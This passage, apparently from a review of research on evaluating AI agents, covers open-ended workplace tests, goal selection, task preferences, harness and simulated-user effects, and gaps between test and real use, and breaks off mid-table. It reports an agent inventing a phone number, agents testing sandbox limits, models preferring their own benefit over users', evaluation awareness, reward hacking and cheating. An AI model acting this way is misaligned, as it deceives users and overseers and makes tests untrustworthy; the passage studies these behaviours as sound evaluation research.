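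Ten models worked in each folder under four prompts. Three were open: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Each combination of model, folder and prompt had 15 runs of up to 50 steps, for a total of 2,400 runs. Kozachek and Srivastava compared these with 1,000 earlier runs of the same models and prompts in a nearly empty folder.

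Nothing in the four workplaces changes unless the agent changes it, so no emails arrive and no colleagues reply. After the opening prompt, the agent reads only what it has opened or produced. Kozachek and Srivastava can therefore attribute its actions to the agent, whereas in a live office, an agent that writes a report at step 30 might be reacting to an email that arrived at step 29. In the equations for dynamic interaction, the absence of outside events amounts to holding $E_t$ constant. If the model, prompt and folder are also the same, any remaining differences between runs come from chance in the model's output.

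With the open prompts, agents read at least some of the workplace's records in 96.9% of runs, but they wrote a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. With the explicit task, they did one of these in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that agents summarised files they had not read. Some of these summaries may have been adequate, though, because an agent that described the folder from its file names and introductory file would count as not having read the records.

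Much of the activity under all four prompts was repetition. Exploring the folder took up 84.1% of all steps, and in 27.3% of steps the agent reread a file it had already read. By the end of the open-ended runs, the outcomes were:

| State at the end of the run | Share of open-ended runs |
|---|---|
| No file written, agent ran until the limit | 80.3% |
| No file written, agent read several records and stopped | 2.7% |
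| Only empty or generic files | 6.3% |
| A file that agreed with the records | 9.3% |
| A file that contradicted the records | 1.4% |

### Differences between models and between workplaces

The averages hide very large differences between models. This table gives the share of open-ended runs in which each model produced something, with both sets of runs cut off at 50 steps:

| | Nearly empty folder | Workplaces |
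|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 18.3% |
| Six other models | 0% to 1.3% | 0% to 4.4% |
| Average of all ten | 16.0% | 18.7% |

The four workplaces, by contrast, hardly differed, with averages between 17.6% and 20.4%. Whether an agent read the records explains little of the gap between models. The agent read no records in about 56 of the 1,800 open-ended workplace runs. Even if all 56 were among the 180 runs of Apertus, which produced the most, or the 180 of Gemma 3 12B, which produced nothing, the two models' reading rates would differ by only 31 percentage points. By Kitagawa's formula, the selection part could then be at most 31 of the 90 points between them, and the response part at least 59.

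That limit concerns only whether an agent opened any records, not which ones it opened. The folders were also small, with nine to eleven files besides the introductory ones. Agents in *WorkWorlds* missed far more when they had hundreds of files to search.

The average rose by only 2.7 points when agents had a workplace to explore, which could be due to chance. But Claude Sonnet 4 rose by 21.6 points and Qwen by 18.3, while Llama fell by 15.4. To test whether chance could explain these shifts, Kozachek and Srivastava shuffled the labels "empty folder" and "workplace" among each model's runs. Ignoring direction, the real shifts averaged 7.5 points, while 95% of the shuffled versions averaged 3.6 or less. A test that reported only the average would have suggested that the environment made no difference.

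The models ranked similarly in both environments by how often they produced something, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it appears, because six of the ten models produced nothing in the nearly empty folder and so could not be ranked against one another there. One of those six, Qwen, came fourth in the workplaces.

For reading, the rank correlation was only 0.19. Kozachek and Srivastava note that the nearly empty folder had only two files besides the introductory ones, so it could not show which models would consult real records. The correlation may also be low because almost every model read almost every time in the workplaces, so there was little difference between models to rank.

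Agents tested the limits of their environment, for example by trying to import blocked software, more often in the nearly empty folder (0.87 steps per run) than in the workplaces (0.34). This effect of the environment was the same whichever models the researchers left out. An agent that behaves well in a full folder may therefore behave less well in a sparse one. But the wording of the prompt also mattered, since rephrasing it in the nearly empty folder reduced one model's rate from around three such steps per run to almost none.

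Wording also affected how often models produced something. Across four rephrasings and four workplaces, Llama did so in 30% to 100% of runs, although what it wrote was always generic. Its rate went from 53% to 100% even when Kozachek and Srivastava reran an identical prompt in the city workplace, with 15 runs each time. The ranking of the models was again fairly stable, at 0.85. The data therefore provide stronger support for claims about what kind of thing a model tends to do than for claims about how often it does it.

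### Reasons for doing so little

Doing nothing may be a sensible response when the instruction sets no task. In 32.4% of the open-ended workplace runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, compared with 1.2% in the nearly empty folder. The agents had no way to ask a user in this harness, so the study counts these runs as inaction. In real use, some of these agents would probably have asked what to do, and the answer would have become part of their context.

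Kozachek and Srivastava did 600 more runs with the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" to test whether a slightly clearer request would help. The nine models that were also in the main study produced something in 19% of runs, compared with 17% under the open prompts. They mentioned a matter that needed a decision in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. This inaction is harder to excuse than under the open prompts, since the models had been asked to find work.

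Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4, which the provider no longer offered. The new model worked on such a matter in 87% of runs and wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. No other model wrote such a file under this prompt. This difference is a reason to be cautious about applying the study's averages to current agents. Four of the study's ten models are small, with 7 to 12 billion weights, and Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025. Kozachek and Srivastava describe their models as a sample from a changing set, chosen on an academic budget.

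They also acknowledge that agents which normally respond to events will look passive in a folder where nothing happens. *OpenLife* (2026) observed long-running agents in an open, changing world, where they also mostly reacted to events at first and started little themselves. As more agents joined, they reacted more to one another. Their low initiative was partly due to the harness, whose standard instructions described the agent as a personal assistant with "no independent goals" and made it stay silent when idle. Low initiative in such a setup may come from the instructions as much as from the model.

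More activity isn't necessarily better. Apertus wrote only generic files in 52% of its open-ended workplace runs. Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice. It picked Mistral Small, one of the least productive models, because none of its files was generic or contradicted the records.

### Six potions to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models choose goals. It adapts a computer game that 175 people had played. Players choose one of six potions, guess the sequence of two or four ingredients that makes it, and learn whether they were right. After a short practice with assigned potions, they choose freely 144 times, then take a surprise test on all six. Five models each played a text version 50 times. One of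 them, Centaur, was trained on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

| | Chose the same potion as last time | Correct on potions they chose | Correct on the six potions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

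GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept using it. An agent that knew only one of the six recipes would score about 17% when the experimenter sets the goals, close to GPT-5's 22%. GPT-5 beats Gemini by 17 points on goals the models chose, but loses by 77 points on assigned goals. Free choice makes GPT-5 look better here because it chose a goal it could already achieve.

Molinaro and colleagues measure how widely players spread their choices with entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of choices that go to potion $i$, the entropy is

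$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{6}p_i\ln p_i,$$

and $e^H$ is the number of potions that would give the same entropy if the player chose them equally often. People averaged 1.67, equivalent to about 5.3 potions. Gemini's average was equivalent to about 4.5 potions and GPT-5's to 1.1.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept to one potion, but usually without finding the recipe. In all 50 games, its favourite was the first potion on the list. When the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves but kept the game's structure, its success rate on goals it chose rose from 7% to 45%. Its low score with potions was therefore partly due to the game's theme.

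Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task is meant to encourage. But a player who thinks the goal is to brew potions successfully has good reason to repeat a recipe that works. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, though when the researchers prompted it to think step by step, it repeated its choices even more often (98%) and scored 32% in the test. Telling the models that they were students in an experiment made little difference. The conclusions also stayed the same when a newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original game on screen.

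The study also reports that runs of the same model varied much less than people did, as one would expect from repeated runs of a single subject. That matters to anyone who wants to replace human participants with a model, but the large variation between models is more relevant to comparing agents. The results reflect both a model's choices and the context they created, since the potion a model chose determined which recipes it could learn. To separate the two, an experimenter could assign GPT-5 the sequence of goals that Gemini chose and see whether GPT-5 learns all six recipes.

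Agents' choices of goals may become more alike when they can see what others choose. In the interview *Shoshannah Tekofsky on how AI agents suck at personality tests*, a staff member of the AI Village, where ten models run continuously on their own computers, describes a week when the agents elected a leader to set their project. All of them voted for DeepSeek, some reasoning that it already had the most votes. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that testing agents one at a time could overstate how much their goals differ when they work together.

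### Which tasks models prefer

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks and told it to complete whichever it preferred, as described in the model's May 2025 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model). The tasks differed in difficulty, topic, type and likely impact. Over 75 rounds, Anthropic calculated an Elo rating for each task, a score used in chess, which rose when the model picked that task over another. Some options, such as "Do nothing", let the model opt out, and Anthropic used their average rating as the zero point.

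Claude Opus 4 would generally rather do nothing than help with something harmful. Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% rated below zero, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. The model also preferred open requests such as "Do anything you like" to tasks with set instructions, and weakly preferred easier tasks.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, tended instead to prefer harder tasks. *Task Preferences*, a summary of its system card, describes a test with 3,600 artificial tasks in which its preferences correlated more strongly with difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model to show a significant preference for tasks that gave it more autonomy. Claude Opus 4 had given high ratings to designing a cheap water filter and to designing an art installation about the senses of animals. Both tasks also appear in Mythos Preview's system card, where,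 in one example, the model chose the installation although its reasoning described the filter as more useful.

Anthropic found that four Claude models had much the same least favourite tasks, mainly requests for help with harassment, sabotage and hacking. Their favourites varied somewhat more, with Claude Haiku 4.5 tending towards debugging and mathematical proofs, and Mythos Preview towards philosophy and inventing languages. If this carries over to real work, models from the same developer will reject similar tasks but may choose differently among harmless ones.

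The framing of a question affects such choices. Anthropic also asked models to choose between a change that would benefit the model and a minor benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own benefit 47% of the time under a neutral wording and 80% when the question came from Anthropic's "model welfare team". The rate was 90% with an added note that training might lead models to undervalue their welfare. The models ranked in the same order under every wording, much as the ranking in *Read and Ignore* was more stable than the rates.

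These tests show which of two short descriptions a model picks. That choice may differ from what the model says it prefers and from what it would do in a longer job. Eleos AI, a research organisation whose assessment Anthropic includes in the card, found that Mythos Preview reported its preferences largely consistently, but that these reports only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. An outside test of GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, *do llms have stable preferences*, found that the two models' ratings agreed in direction but sometimes differed considerably in strength. The ratings also changed depending on whether the model answered in free text or in a structured format. The format is normally part of the harness, so two developers who give the same model the same list of tasks might see it choose different ones.

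## How much scores move when the fixed parts of a test change

A benchmark's designer fixes many things for every agent, including the answer format, the harness, whoever plays the user, and often the files. In *WorkWorlds*, switching the expert who picked the files changed pass rates by 6.6 points on average. Researchers can measure how much a score depends on one of these parts by changing only that part.

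Because the designer makes the change, such experiments are evidence about the effect of context. They are only indirect evidence about the agent's own choices, because they show how much a test's setup can change the agent's options and the results of its choices.

### Two kinds of validity

A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named for, and external validity if it also holds outside the test. The invented billing test that always supplies the payment records could have construct validity but lack external validity. It would measure how well agents decide on refunds when they have the records, but it would mislead a company whose agents have to open the records themselves.

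In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) describe a failure of construct validity in their own work. They had language models play buyers and sellers of hotel bookings, and tested whether two marketplace rules increased welfare, defined as the buyer's gain plus the seller's profit. One rule barred questions about the buyer's budget, urgency and alternatives. The other barred sellers from including extras, such as breakfast, in the basic offer.

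The rules seemed to work well, but the markets with and without them also differed in format. Without the rules, the buyer had to accept or reject a whole bundle. With them, the buyer could pick the best combination of extras. Zhu and Chang then gave both markets the same format and the same buying procedure:

| Size of the Qwen2.5 model | Original welfare gain | Gain with the same format | 95% confidence interval |
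|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 87.4 | 7.2 | −8.1 to 23.8 |
| 3 billion | 35.0 | −13.9 | −26.2 to −5.2 |
| 14 billion | 28.8 | 23.8 | −1.5 to 56.6 |

For the two smaller models, the score named "effect of the rules" had mostly measured the effect of the format.

The sellers called "self-interested" may not have fit that description either. When Zhu and Chang told the seller to push harder for profit, its average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8, though that comparison covers only three buyers with two runs each, so chance could explain it. Whether the sellers really pursued profit matters because the rules reduced welfare by 24.5 when scripted sellers maximised profit, but raised it by 18.7 when scripted sellers forced inefficient extras on buyers.

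Zhu and Chang cite *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, which found that language-model benchmarks often rely on weakly stated assumptions to connect a score with the quality it is named after. Those assumptions may still be true, so the review shows that the problem is hard to rule out, not that most scores are wrong.

### The same model in different harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether agents can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave, all of which people can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every developer's models alike, and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which manages the context with features that OpenAI designed.

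The Standard score is better for comparing models from different developers, and ARC Prize uses it for that. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what customers would get if they used OpenAI's own features. The two scores alone do not show which features made the difference, or how much of it came from what the software kept in the context and how much from the model's own notes. They also do not show whether the same features would help other models.

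To learn whether a harness helps all models or only some, researchers have to run several models in several harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, on 107 medical tasks. It ran each combination three times per task, for a total of 8,025 runs. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks, but ran each combination only once per task.

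The first row of the table below gives the shares of variation that Wang and colleagues report, averaged over four kinds of task. The other two rows show the results of applying the calculation used for Ana and Ben to the average scores that Yao and colleagues publish.

| | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedicalHarness* | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| *Harness-Bench*, all ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% | part of the interaction |
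| *Harness-Bench*, without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% | part of the interaction |

In both studies, the model accounts for the most variation in scores, and the harness alone accounts for about a ninth. The share due to the interaction between model and harness is much less stable. Leaving out one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in the harness OpenCode but only 25.9 in Goose, more than halves that share. As in the research on persons and situations, such shares describe the particular models and harnesses in a study.

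The interaction is what changes rankings. This table shows some of the average scores in *Harness-Bench*:

| | Claude Code | OpenCode | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 69.5 | 67.2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 |

GLM-5.3 scores higher than the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code but lower in Nanobot, where GLM-5.3-Flash has the highest score of all ten models. Kimi-K3 ranks ninth in Claude Code and ties for third in OpenCode. With one run per task, a two-point gap could easily be chance, but Kimi-K3's 9.5-point gap is harder to explain by chance.

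The effect of the harness also depends on how tasks are scored. GLM-5.3's average scores in OpenCode and Codex differ by only 1.7 points, but OpenCode leads by 13.5 percentage points when only fully completed tasks count.

Small tests can make harness effects look larger than they are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites differences between harnesses of up to nearly 48 percentage points for one model on SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has only 50 tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved between six and ten of 15 customer-service tasks, depending on the harness. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran twice in the same harness, it solved 11 tasks the first time and 13 the second, a difference half the size of the paper's largest harness effect. In *MedicalHarness*, the best harness for a model had a clear lead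 over the next best in only two of 20 comparisons.

### What the harness changes

In *MedicalHarness*, the harness mattered most when agents had to find a fact in the files of 70 to 100 earlier conversations with a patient. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for 40% of the variation there. This might suggest that the harnesses changed what the agents found, since the agents had to choose what to read.

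Wang and colleagues found that most of the differences arose because agents in some harnesses more often ended a run without giving an answer. On the patient histories and a set of clinical calculations, the share of runs with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. In the harness ZeroClaw, for example, the model Qwen3.6 reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs. A benchmark that counts missing answers as wrong would treat these timeouts as calculation errors. On the questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

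Wang and colleagues also built a harness with parts they could switch off one at a time. When they stopped it from summarising old material, Qwen3.6's score on browser tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.05, because the history outgrew the input limit, which they had deliberately set low, in 67 of 72 runs. The ordinary harnesses summarised old material in only 2% to 5% of runs, so summarising can't explain much of the difference between those harnesses.

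In another version, the agent had to search for tools instead of seeing them all in a list. This gave it more control over which tool descriptions entered its context, but models could now fail by finding a suitable tool and then calling it by name, when the harness accepted only calls through a special function. Qwen3.6 made this mistake in 95 of 96 calculation runs and used three times as many tokens for the same score. On the patient histories, its score fell by 14 points. A designer could mistake such a result for evidence that the model chooses tools badly.

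One pair of runs in *Harness-Bench* comes closer to showing the effect of the agent's own choice of context. GPT-5.6 Luna had to collect application documents, and in both Hermes and Goose it received the same details about two attachments, a revised CV and a declaration that was still valid. In Hermes, it downloaded only the CV, so it recorded the declaration as missing and sent the applicant an unnecessary reminder. It later checked the files it had selected and found nothing wrong. In Goose, it kept both documents and sent no reminder. But Yao and colleagues ran each version only once, so the harness may not have caused the difference in which files the agent chose.

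### Ranking models or ranking whole agents

A leaderboard can still be useful when harnesses affect scores, because it may rank agents in their harnesses accurately. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, examined nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated how well the rankings would hold if the tasks changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. This reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness. It was between 0.15 and 0.84 for models alone, whose ranking would also have to hold if the harness changed.

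More tasks do not solve this problem. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance of lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{MH}^2$ the variance of the advantages that particular models have in particular harnesses, and $n_H$ the number of harnesses in the test. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of the model ranking would rise to

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MH}^2/n_H}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.91 with ten. Epstein's argument for averaging uses the same arithmetic. Averaging removes only the influences that vary between observations, so it can't remove the influence of a harness that is used for all of them.

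Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings on these benchmarks by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. They project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would help more, raising reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three harnesses. For example, the estimated agreement between harnesses on the order of the models on Online-Mind2Web is 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. High reliability also doesn't guarantee validity, because a test can rank the same agents in the same order every time but rank them by something other than what it is meant to measure.

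### When a model plays the customer

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench with 451 people from the United States. They played customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks, and three different people did each task. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 models as the customer. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, stayed the same throughout.

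In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, in the same role, replied in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns to finish and GPT-4o needed three. Such differences were common:

| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
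|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changes of approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks when people played the user. It did better with most of the general-purpose models in that role, succeeding in 77.8% of tasks with the most favourable one. It did worse with four models trained specially to imitate people or users. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following the role instructions. Some spoke as if they were the customer-service agent.

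The customer's replies are part of the agent's self-chosen context, but what the agent asks matters less when the customer volunteers all the details. An agent that asks the right question has an advantage over one that doesn't when the customer is terse, but the two may look equally good when a simulated customer has already supplied the answer. Zhou and colleagues did not test this directly, because only one agent talked with people, so their study shows that simulated customers raise the success rate but not that they change which agent comes first. The ranking would stay the same if every agent lost 14 points with people.

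The participants may themselves have been easier to deal with than real customers. They had no money at stake, and Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a model judged that the person had made a reasonable effort to play the role. This filter probably removed some of the least cooperative people, who make real customer service harder.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also concluded that the simulations are unreliable substitutes for real people. An opinion article in the Hindustan Times, *When AI plays the customer*, describes a study by Liang Chen, who used records of 2,790 conversations in which an AI agent tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking service to real people. Models received the history of each conversation and wrote the customer's next reply. They imitated buyers fairly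 well, but among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real replies showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. An agent trained on such simulations could learn to pressure customers who in reality would just leave.

Better instructions have helped only partly. When Chen told the models they could end the conversation, the models became more resistant overall, even when playing people who had made a purchase. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but also used twice as many expressions of uncertainty as people did. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

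### Repeatable tests and realistic ones

A simulated customer is still useful because it can take part in thousands of conversations under the same instructions. Fixing parts of a test lets researchers repeat it and attribute a difference in scores to whatever they changed. Wang and colleagues could estimate the effect of the harness only because they kept the tasks, models and time limits the same across all five harnesses.

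A fixed rule can suit some ways of working better than others. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes a benchmark from the software company Kamiwaza AI that always loads the same 29 tools and allows one tool call per round, with at most 20 rounds. One task is to create a set of folders and files. An agent that creates them one at a time can run out of rounds after a few failed calls, while an agent that writes a short program can finish in a single round. Both might succeed without the limit, so the effect of tool choice on the score depends partly on how many rounds the designer allowed.

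*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complement to benchmarks. In an open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and researchers study the logs closely instead of relying on a single score.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks may overstate what agents can do, because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. They argue that benchmarks may also understate it, when a capable agent fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA, or when its budget is too low to show what it can do.

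In their own first evaluation, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded, with one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some login details were. It also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app accounted for $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review. A coding benchmark that stopped once the app worked would not have recorded the invented phone number or most of the cost. A real store may also give an agent fewer signs that it is being tested, which matters if models behave differently when they recognise a test.

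In live settings, events outside the agent's control also affect the result, which is why Kozachek and Srivastava used unchanging folders. If Apple rejected a second agent's app, the cause could be a worse app, a stricter reviewer or a recent change in the rules. Repeating the test would average out some of these outside effects, but 20 runs for each of two agents would cost about $40,000 if each run cost as much as the first.

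Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this objection. They write that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents, so open-world evaluations are better at showing what an agent can do than at ranking agents. They add that a later agent may find more help online, including reports of how earlier agents did the same task. A successful run under favourable conditions shows that success is possible, but is little evidence of how often it would happen.

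A fixed test can still be somewhat realistic. *WorkWorlds*, for example, combined a large selection of real company files with records that stayed the same in every run. For the parts of a job that involve other people, Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users to compare agents broadly. They then recommend having real people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

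## Whether fixed-context tests understate variation in use

Repeating some tasks with real people can show whether a ranking of agents holds outside a test. It does not show whether the agents differ as much in the test as they do at work. One argument says they differ less in the test, because in use they choose part of what they respond to. It has four premises:

1. In use, an agent's own actions determine part of its context.
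2. The agent's behaviour depends on that context.
3. Agents choose differently from one another, or reach contexts that tests lack.
4. Fixed-context tests supply the context instead.

If all four are true, the argument goes, such tests understate how much behaviour varies in use.

### Three kinds of variation

Whether it follows that fixed-context tests understate variation in use depends on the kind of variation. Variation between models is how much their average results differ. Variation between contexts is how much one model's behaviour changes from one context to another. Variation between repeated runs is how much the results differ when the same model starts again with the same request, harness and files.

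For variation between models, the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Let $t$ be a model's average score in the test and $s$ the amount by which its average changes in real use, so that its score in use is $t+s$. Across a group of models,

$$\operatorname{Var}(t+s)=\operatorname{Var}(t)+\operatorname{Var}(s)+2\operatorname{Cov}(t,s).$$

The test understates the variation between models only if the last two terms have a positive sum. If every model's score changes by the same amount, both terms are zero, and the test measures the differences between models correctly, although each score is off by that amount. If the models that score lowest in the test gain most from choosing their own context, the covariance is negative and the test may overstate the variation.

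Suppose a test supplies last year's accounts only as a scan, and one agent misreads the figures in 30% of runs and another in 10%. At work, the folder also contains a spreadsheet of the same accounts. Both agents open the spreadsheet, and both make mistakes in 5% of runs. The test shows a 20-point difference between the agents that does not exist in use. Of the four premises, only the one that the agents choose differently is false here, and both agents still reach a context that the test lacks.

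The argument works better for repeated runs. If $Y$ is the result of a run and $C$ the context that the agent reaches in it, the variance of the results has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid C)]+\operatorname{Var}(\operatorname{E}[Y\mid C]).$$

A test that fixes the context removes the second part, which can't be negative. For agent A in the billing example, the total variance is 0.078, and 0.011 of it comes from whether the agent has read the payment records. A test that always supplies the records would give an error rate of 5% and a variance of 0.048. A test that never supplies them would give an error rate of 40% and a variance of 0.24, because single results are much harder to predict at that rate. So even for repeated runs, a test can overstate the variation if its designer picks a context in which the agent is unusually erratic.

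The amount of variation a test shows between contexts depends on the range of contexts it includes. A test with one context shows none, while a test built from extreme cases may show more than an agent's normal work would.

### How well the premises hold

An agent's actions bring in part of its context, since this is how the software works. The user's request can dictate these actions, especially in short jobs. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that a typical agentic run can involve hundreds of tool calls. Few users would dictate more than a handful of them.

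There is also good evidence that behaviour depends on context, but experimenters often compare contexts that differ far more than two files in the same folder do. Their results may therefore exaggerate how much an agent's own choice of context can change its behaviour. In *WorkWorlds*, agents did far better on criteria for which they had read the evidence, which partly answers this objection. But Gemini Deep Research did almost as well on medical exam questions without web search as with it. What an agent reads matters most when it lacks information it needs.

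The weakest premise is that agents choose differently from one another. Models favour many of the same tools and websites, possibly because their developers train them on similar material. In *WorkWorlds*, differences in how models find evidence seem to explain much of one gap between models but almost none of another.

A defender can still rely on the second half of the premise, that agents reach contexts which tests lack. This is easier to support, but it shows that tests miss some behaviour, not that they understate the differences between agents. Suppose that in use, every agent checking a budget opens an outdated draft, which the test's designer had left out of the test folder, and they all make the same mistake. The test doesn't show how the agents behave after reading the draft, but it doesn't hide any difference between them.

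Tests only partly supply the context, since most agent benchmarks limit the available material but let the agent choose from it.

### Warnings in a test and in real work

Few studies compare a test directly with real use, because outsiders rarely have access to usage records. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) had such access at OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they studied six models on long tasks in which an agent comes across something relevant to safety, such as a warning, and has to decide how to respond. They compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

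All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), a news report on the study. Researchers more often worry that a model will behave well in a test and badly when it thinks nobody is checking.

Because these gaps in score level were unequal, some of the differences between models in the test must also have been wrong. For the models with the smallest and largest gaps, the difference in test scores was 27.2 points away from the difference in use.

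Whether the test overstates or understates the difference between the two models depends on their scores. Suppose the model with the larger gap scored 30% in the test and the other scored 60%. In use, they would score 67.4% and 70.2%, so the test would show a difference of 30 points when the difference in use was about 3. If their test scores were instead 50% and 45%, they would score 87.4% and 55.2% in use, and the test would show a difference of 5 points when the difference in use was about 32.

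OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that models with better scores in this test also tended to do better in real use. However, the differences between their scores did not accurately reflect how far apart they were in real use. The comparison covered six models, so it is encouraging but weak evidence that such tests rank models correctly in general.

Infobae also reports two caveats from Hsu and Arnesen, that the matching between test and real cases is approximate and that six models are too few for broad conclusions. The first is important here because a test's designer puts the warning in the agent's way, while in real work an agent meets a warning partly because of what it and its user did before. A careful agent may avoid risky commands and so meet fewer warnings, or ones that are easier to respect. Some of the better behaviour in real use could therefore come from easier cases.

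### Evaluation awareness as a rival explanation

Hsu and Arnesen explain the gaps differently. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Infobae, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. When models correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts, compared with 46.1% overall. When they inferred the opposite aim, resisting prompt injection (an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads), they succeeded in only 22.8%. An agent that mistakes a warning for such an attack has a good reason to ignore it.

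These figures alone could mislead, because the attempts in which a model guesses wrong may also be the harder ones. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Naming the correct aim raised success substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it, but saying only that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most cases the models already suspected a test and the statement gave them little new information.

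Other experiments found that plainly telling a model it is being evaluated can change its behaviour. *WARP*, a study of six models on four tests of browser agents, found that an explicit evaluation cue reduced the success of prompt injection attacks by 10.9 percentage points on one test, while a neutral text of the same length did not. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour rises when researchers remove a model's awareness of being evaluated and falls when they add it.

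The kind of test a model thinks it is taking may explain some of the conflict. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of safety. OpenAI uses a broader term, metagaming, for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. Its *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) points out that such reasoning can be wrong. For example, a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but conclude that it must follow all instructions to pass.

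Awareness can also change how far apart models are. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour:

| Share of runs in which the model cheated | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
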